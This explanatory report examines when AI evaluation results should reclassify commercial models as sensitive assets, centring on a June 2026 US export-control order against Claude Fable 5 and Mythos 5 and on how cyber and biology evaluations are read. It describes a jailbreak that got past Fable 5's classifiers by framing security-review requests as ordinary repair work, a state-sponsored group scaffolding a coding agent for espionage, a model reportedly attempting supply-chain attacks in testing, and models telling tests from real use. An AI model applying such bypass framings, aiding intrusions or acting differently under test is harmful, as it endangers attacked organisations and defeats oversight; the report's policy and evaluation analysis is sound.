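# When an evaluation result should reclassify a commercial AI model as a sensitive asset

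## What it means to reclassify a model

Reclassifying an AI model means changing its legal or security status so that new duties or restrictions apply. A government can do this by placing the model in an official category, requiring a licence before foreigners may use it or, in the most extreme case, declaring it secret. A developer can do a milder version alone by tightening its own security. The question arises when a developer or a government tests a commercial model and finds that it can help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. The best-known case so far dates from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its Claude models.

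### One model, many uses

A general-purpose model is one piece of software that can do many kinds of task, such as answering legal questions, translating or writing computer code. It learns these abilities in training instead of having each one programmed. Developers feed enormous amounts of text, images and code to a network of simple processing units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units each time the network gets something wrong. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. The product that customers see usually includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field with over 100 contributors, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

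The same model can help both programmers and attackers because they want mostly the same work done. A programmer securing a website asks the model to find a flaw in the code, and often to write a small program proving that the flaw is real. An attacker asks for the same help but does not intend to fix the flaw. In one competition that the survey cites, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability useful for both defense and attack. Biology has a similar overlap, since help with reading papers and troubleshooting laboratory work is useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants a weapon. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous ability before releasing the model.

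### What a rule can take hold of

A rule can apply to a model's weights, to hosted access, to single outputs, or to the knowledge of how the model was built. A rule written for one of these may do almost nothing about the others.

The weights come closest to an ordinary object because they are a file that people can copy, steal, ship or publish. Some developers publish them on purpose in an open-weight release, which lets anyone with enough computing power run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein also pointed out that when a company serves a model over the internet, the weights never leave its servers, so a control on weights affects the company's foreign employees and not its customers. The employees are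 affected because US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. Some of those employees may be the researchers who would fix the problem.

Hosted access is use of a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. US officials long treated this kind of access as a service rather than an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, took that position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*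 (2026). The June 2026 order departed from that position, and the department's power to do so is disputed. China's draft export controls of October 2026 make a similar distinction, covering the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An account affiliated with Chinese state television, quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), said the draft also excludes websites and mobile apps.

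That distinction doesn't hold completely. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers, so a customer with only hosted access can copy some of the first model's ability. Researchers have tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, although they needed a decent model to start from. The Harvard essayist doubts that this turns access into an export. US rules exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export definition even though an engineer can, with enough effort, reconstruct the source code from them, and distillation looks like the same kind of laborious extraction.

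A single output, such as a working attack script or a design for a radar component, can be controlled even when the model is not, because US export law defines controlled information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute put plain questions, with no attempt at trickery, to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled military data. The testers built nothing to check the answers, so the result establishes that the legal problem exists but is weak evidence of how much a weapons programme would gain. Controlling individual outputs is the most precise approach in principle, since it leaves harmless answers alone, but it is very hard to carry out. Deciding whether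 one technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the decision depends partly on the reader's nationality, which the provider usually cannot verify. The provider may still be liable, because civil liability for export violations is strict and a user's trickery does not automatically excuse the company.

Know-how covers the training recipe, the choice of data and the many small tricks that make a large training run succeed. Much of it sits in people's heads and goes with them when they change jobs. US export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, which is broad enough to cover a training recipe once the model itself is a controlled item. The record of such controls is discouraging. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recall that the United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, that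 the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and that the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Know-how is also hard to classify from a test result, because the test measured one finished model and much the same recipe at a smaller scale produces models that raise no concern.

### The vocabulary of testing

Five terms recur in every argument about test results.

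- An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, for example, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, against a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to cross, and it reached step 17 on average, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.
- *Elicitation* is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through tools, prompting, extra training or more computing time. A tester might give the model a debugger and a hundred attempts instead of one.
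- *Uplift* is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose 3 novices in 20 complete a laboratory procedure with an internet search, and 9 in 20 complete it when they also have the model; the difference is the uplift.
- *Safeguards* are measures that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. A filter that blocks questions about making a nerve agent is one.
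- A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Breaking a forbidden request into small, innocent-looking steps sometimes works.

An evaluation may show that a model has a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards over a known ability have failed. A developer can often repair a filter, but the ability stays in the weights. In the July 2026 tests, the government teams switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure their maximum ability. Those scores describe what someone who stole the weights might get, not what a paying customer gets, so a reclassification rule has to specify which of the two it refers to.

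### From house rules to state secrets

The possible changes of status run from measures a company adopts for itself to full government secrecy. In rough order of legal weight they are:

1. Stricter security inside the company. The developer binds itself, for instance by letting fewer employees near the weights or by adding filters before release. Twelve companies published or updated plans of this kind in 2025, and several released models with extra safeguards that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Breaking such a plan is not unlawful in itself, unless a statute or contract has made the promise binding.

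2. A government designation. Officials place the model in a named class, and the effect depends on what the law hangs on the name. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold, and since developers take part voluntarily the label alone makes nothing unlawful. European law has more bite. The EU's AI Office may demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, on powers published in the EU AI Act, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank. A provider that refuses breaks the law.

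3. An export licence requirement. This binds whoever sends the item abroad or releases it to a foreign person. Doing so without a licence becomes unlawful, while sales to citizens and permanent residents at home stay legal. The Commerce Department alone investigates and enforces violations, both civil and criminal, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The department can put a whole class of items on its control list, or it can send one company an is-informed letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for a given export. The list has no entry for model weights at present. A January 2025 rule created one for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and BIS formally deleted it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).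 (The new rule does restrict remote access, but to advanced chips in data centres and not to models.)

4. Control as a defence article, under the arms export rules that the State Department runs. This binds the maker as well as the exporter. A US company that makes defence articles must register with the department, and it generally may not share the article or its technical data with any foreign person, its own engineers included, without approval. In doubtful cases the department issues a commodity jurisdiction determination, a ruling on whether an item falls under arms export law.

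5. Classification as secret. This binds everyone who holds the information. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, and passing it to anyone else can be a crime. US secrecy rules mostly cover information that the government itself owns or controls, which makes a private company's product an odd fit. The great exception is Restricted Data, the legal category of nuclear weapons and nuclear material information that is secret unless the government declassifies it.

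Secrecy makes sense for weights and know-how, which a holder can lock away, but very little sense for a service with public customers. Export control could conceivably cover all four objects, which is partly why lawyers disagree so much about what it covers now.

### Why a model fits these rules badly

An official can classify a missile guidance unit from its drawings because its designer knows what it is for before anyone builds it. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably in general-purpose models as developers scale up training, and developers discover them by testing the trained model or from users after release. Tests often overstate how useful a model will be in messy real conditions. They can also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Any status assigned before testing would therefore be a guess, and a status based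 on the first test should be provisional.

Ability also depends on how a model is used. Developers and users add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through a long task, and they can get better answers by using more computing time on each question. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built such a framework around Anthropic's commercial coding agent, mostly from unsophisticated open-source tools, and used it to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The group needed no special version of the model. A test score is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a measurement of ability, since the next person may have better tools or more patience. A model can also cross a threshold, the level of measured or expected ability at which a rule changes its status, months after release without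 any change to its weights.

A model reclassified after release may already have millions of users. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, many of them at work. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some businesses that had built the models into their operations were interrupted in the middle of a task. Although a licence requirement is only the middle of the five steps, this one had the effect of a worldwide recall. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, and reclassifying the model does not retrieve them. Acting on the same finding before release is far less disruptive, which gives rule-makers a strong reason to want early testing.

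### The decisions a rule-maker faces

A rule-maker must first decide whether a score on a simulated network is enough evidence or whether testers must show uplift for real people, and whether a jailbreak counts in the same way as a new ability. The threshold depends on those decisions, because a benchmark score has no clear meaning until someone specifies how testers must run the benchmark and how much elicitation they must use. The rule-maker should then choose a legal form that suits the object that needs controlling, though officials in a hurry tend to use whichever power already exists.

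A reclassification rule must specify who decides individual cases. This could be the developer, an intelligence agency with a classified test, a regulator applying published criteria, or some combination of these. The choice affects how quickly a decision can be made and whether anyone outside can check it. The rule must also state which restrictions follow from a finding, whom they apply to, how long they last, and what would end them.

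The last decision, which affects all the earlier ones, is how to keep developers testing. A company that expects to lose its foreign customers over a bad result has a reason to test late, weakly, or not at all. This is hard to detect from outside the company, and the rule depends on those same tests for its evidence.

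## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released that Tuesday. Rozenshtein called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide the same night. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later without having published the test results behind it or any criteria for ending it.

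### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable 5 and block requests that look like harmful cyber work. According to Uren's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026), questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology or copying the model went instead to Opus 4.8, a weaker Claude model.

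The public product's safety therefore depended on those safeguards. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would have given any Fable 5 customer much of that ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did expect people to find narrower ones.

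Anthropic had also set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A jailbreak could therefore bypass the safeguards without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic believes this happened in June.

### From release to shutdown

Anonymous sources disagree about whether the government had accepted the 9 June release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official whom Uren cites said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release and that the company had declined.

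On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. The Amazon researchers had found a way to phrase requests that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

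Amazon's authorship of the report is well supported, but the role of other companies is less clear. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning, while Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that five other companies found the workaround themselves. Anthropic's posts name only Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

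Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at the company said that in a call at 1 pm Eastern time, Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and customers had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which Bloomberg obtained and NewsTimes quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the two models to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever located, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but gave no facts to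 support it. The order's terms would have let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand,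 though he is evidently well connected.

Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was. Its 12 June statement described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities but left out the one exploit demonstration, which its 30 June post added. By then the company had also tested other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

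Outside support came from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) reports her account that the model refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. She thought this was exactly the help that defenders need. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar point and added that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

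Officials seem to have been worried about what someone might extract from Fable 5 next, while Anthropic judged the finding by what Amazon's researchers had already extracted. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. If the worry was the ability behind the safeguards, the fact that GPT-5.5 can do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do does not address it. Knowing whether the technique gave access to more than the researchers extracted would settle the matter. Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, which Anthropic and Moussouris deny.

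The public evidence favors Anthropic on this point. It named the models it had compared, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and the government has offered nothing as specific. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose the outside reviewer, and the open letter's signers wanted to regain access to a useful tool. Outsiders can't check either side's account without Amazon's report.

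The accusation that Anthropic refused a fix combines two requests, one to withdraw Fable 5 and one to repair it. The company does seem to have refused to withdraw the model when officials first asked. The official who spoke to Axios said so, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report to the same effect. There is much less evidence that Anthropic refused to repair anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never did, and that the first call contained no actionable details. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That complaint accuses Anthropic of arguing when officials wanted it to act, which is a weaker charge than refusal.

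The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted customers. Concern about Chinese access may explain it, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions official concern about partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Politics may also have mattered. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the dispute and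 the order were linked.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since even strong safeguards on a very dangerous ability may leave more risk than a government will accept. But if CAISI made an assessment before 12 June that supported the order, nobody has published it.

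### How the controls came off

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, and officials told the company that the restrictions would end once it met their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change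 the list or the licence terms. Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards but was tightly restricted, thus returned before the public Fable 5, which makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were.

A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July. By the letters' dates, the partial exemption came 14 days after the first letter, and the requirement ended 18 days after it. Some accounts get these intervals wrong. Mayer Brown puts one week between the first two letters, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a freeze of roughly three weeks.

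Before the order was lifted, Anthropic made one technical change to address the finding. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right that an attempt would make the model less useful, but wrong that a fix was impossible, at least for this technique.

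The company made several promises alongside the fix:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
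- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's conditions, as The Next Web summarises them, were similar: detect and address security risks, help to develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the June finding would score very low on the first measure and, because the trick was simple, rather high on the last two. Nobody had an agreed way to combine such scores in June, which is a fair part of why the two sides failed to address each other's arguments.

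Some of the control continued after the order ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so. It also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026). If it collects this data, it could comply with a future order against foreign users without cutting off Americans, which would make such an order easier to issue.

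### The legal basis, step by step

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a section of the export regulations. The order also needed the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States.

**50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The provision expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so the department can impose them by sending a letter to a single company. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a). That subsection requires several departments to consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States.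 It also requires a public comment period.

A model that had been on sale for three days can't have gone through such a process by name. The published extracts from the letter don't point to any wider category that includes frontier models, though the department could reply that it had already identified one. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about this in a letter of 18 June, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In July, Kessler testified that is-informed letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be correct about letters in general, but it leaves open whether anyone had identified the technology.

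The same section contains an exception that commentators have mostly overlooked. For controls under section 4817, paragraph (b)(4) forbids the department to control any technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), the provision that bars sanctions controls on "informational materials." The Harvard Law Review essay does not account for this exception when it states that the export regulations have no such limit. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question that paragraph (b)(4) raises directly.

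**Military intelligence, 15 CFR 744.22.** Paragraph (b) of *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* says BIS may tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end user or be put to a military-intelligence end use. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two embargo groups. It defines the end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, and the end use as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items.

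Mayer Brown concedes that the public record of the models' offensive abilities gives the risk a factual basis. The firm objects to the order's breadth, since nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. Lutnick could answer that a hosted service is easy to misuse from anywhere, so a Chinese military unit might well sign up through a company in a friendly country. That is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the named countries, but a risk that general is hard to call "specific", and the argument doesn't explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic was a diversion risk. The rule also tells officials to review applications with a presumption of denial, so the invitation to apply for a licence was less useful than it appeared.

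Both provisions apply only if the model is a controllable item. A model counts as "technology" only if some other item depends on it, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify one. The Harvard essay suggests Anthropic may have another defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (15 CFR 734.13) sets out the deemed export rule, which depends on what counts as a release of technology or source code. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, which reproduces the regulation, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on technology or source code in speech or writing.

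### Whether hosted access is an export

Whether access counts as a release under the deemed-export rule depends on what the foreign user receives. Anthropic's engineers may handle the weights directly, and the Harvard essay says that access to weights is probably a release. The company might still argue that weights are closer to compiled software, which the rule excludes. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff, but Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June.

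A customer receives only the model's answers, but some answers might themselves be controlled technology, and sending one to a foreign customer would then be a release in writing. Rozenshtein offers this as a possible basis for the order. It would support controlling those particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was disputed. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no category of output, and that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

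The remaining claim is that using the model is itself an export. For a user abroad, the regulation requires an actual shipment or transmission of the item out of the country, and the model stays on its servers. For a foreign user inside the United States, it requires something that reveals the underlying technology, and chatting with the model does not reveal its weights or code. The Commerce Department would probably reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the Harvard essayist's comparison with compiled programs weakens that argument.

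The department's earlier guidance also weakens its position. The advisory opinions on cloud software that BIS had issued since 2009 were still on its website when the order went out. Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote in January that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. That month the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power it lacks to control foreign persons' access to items through the internet or a cloud service. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, said in *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The bill was still pending after the order, and FDD Action urged its passage on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

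A pending bill is imperfect evidence of what current law means, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. The evidence is stronger here because the agency had disclaimed the power for 17 years and the bill's sponsor agreed that the agency lacked it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the best reason for wanting a different answer, which is that access to a capability now crosses borders and may matter as much to a foreign government as possession of the technology. This is a strong argument for changing the law but a weak reading of the existing regulations. A court that took the text and the agency's past statements seriously would probably find that ordinary customers' use of Fable 5 was not an export.

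### The best case for the order

The case for acting quickly is stronger than the case that the law allowed it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's commentary, describes the order as the conservative move: stop the possible export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. The report came from Amazon, a credible company with a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so it was unlikely to be a false alarm meant to hurt a rival. Officials also knew that the public product and the restricted one were the same model. They could not find out in an afternoon whether a small gap in the safeguards led to a larger one, and if it did, hostile users could have extracted working attacks in the meantime. The government could restore the service later but could not take back an attack tool that someone had already obtained. Officials also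 had only existing law to use, because the executive order of 2 June had set up a purely voluntary scheme.

I find no good answer to this argument as a defence of the first day or two.

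## What cyber and biology evaluations can show

The officials who acted on 12 June had one company's report and a few hours to work out what it implied. More time would have helped only if they knew how to interpret the result. The same weights can get very different scores if testers change the task, the budget, the resistance the model meets or whether its safeguards are on.

### Single exercises

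The simplest cyber tests give a model one isolated problem. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which can be checked automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 narrow tasks in four grades, ranging from tasks that would suit a data analyst who knows little about security to expert tasks that would suit someone with ten years' experience. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

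Exercises like these are easy to repeat and good for comparing models. But each tests a single skill, and whoever wrote it has already picked a target with a flaw. The 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time also has only eight tasks at the expert level, the highest grade, so one or two lucky successes can change the success rate at that level substantially.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is harder. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets from a simple crash towards running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. In a joint test with AISI in July, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached that last stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks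 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in September. Within about two months, the benchmark had become too easy to measure further progress by the best models.

Another problem with public tests is that their solutions can end up in training data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself and that no training data could have contained. The two tests cover different skills, so contamination may not fully explain the difference, but a score on a private test deserves more weight.

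### Attacks on whole networks

Real attackers have to string many steps together and recover when one fails. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this in a simulated network without human help, usually starting from a foothold inside. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI afterwards reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10, but with ten attempts each, chance alone could easily produce that difference. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had solved that range before.

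Average scores on a cyber range can mislead. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about half of the attack, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might not get 20 attempts, however. The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm, whereas on a live network a few clumsy attempts might alert the security team.

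AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its designers followed standard defensive practice and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The times and costs for Zero Energy below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

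| Model and date of report | Range | Budget or typical cost of a run | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | limit of 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones | limit of 100 million tokens | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | median 42.6 hours, $429 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | median 15.4 hours, $168 | 12 of 12 |

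The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

The Zero Energy network had automated security controls but nobody monitoring it or responding to attacks. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats the result as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can find its own route through a carefully built network once inside, but weaker evidence that it can break in from outside. It doesn't show whether the model could evade a competent security team. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

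AISI has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy. If officials designated GPT-6.2 Astra a sensitive asset on this result alone, they could not tell whether the latest Claude or Gemini model belonged in the same class.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Some testers use real software instead of a simulation and ask the model to find zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, describes several zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited but GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify. Some were in widely used software and mobile devices.

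Finding a flaw in real software is unusually persuasive evidence of a model's ability, because there is no question about whether the target was realistic. A failure tells testers little, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a proper success rate. Outsiders also have trouble checking how severe the discovered flaws are. Irregular left out the technical details because some of the flaws may still be unpatched.

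Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at spotting vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. The model also did much worse without a live website to probe. A report that a model "found 20 vulnerabilities" might mean 20 suspicious lines of code or 20 working break-ins, so an official should ask which flaws the testers proved against a running system. Amazon's June report, for instance, listed several vulnerabilities but only one demonstrated exploit.

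### What a low score leaves open

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may only have lacked time, tools or good instructions. Thesis9 notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a higher limit to raise its score.

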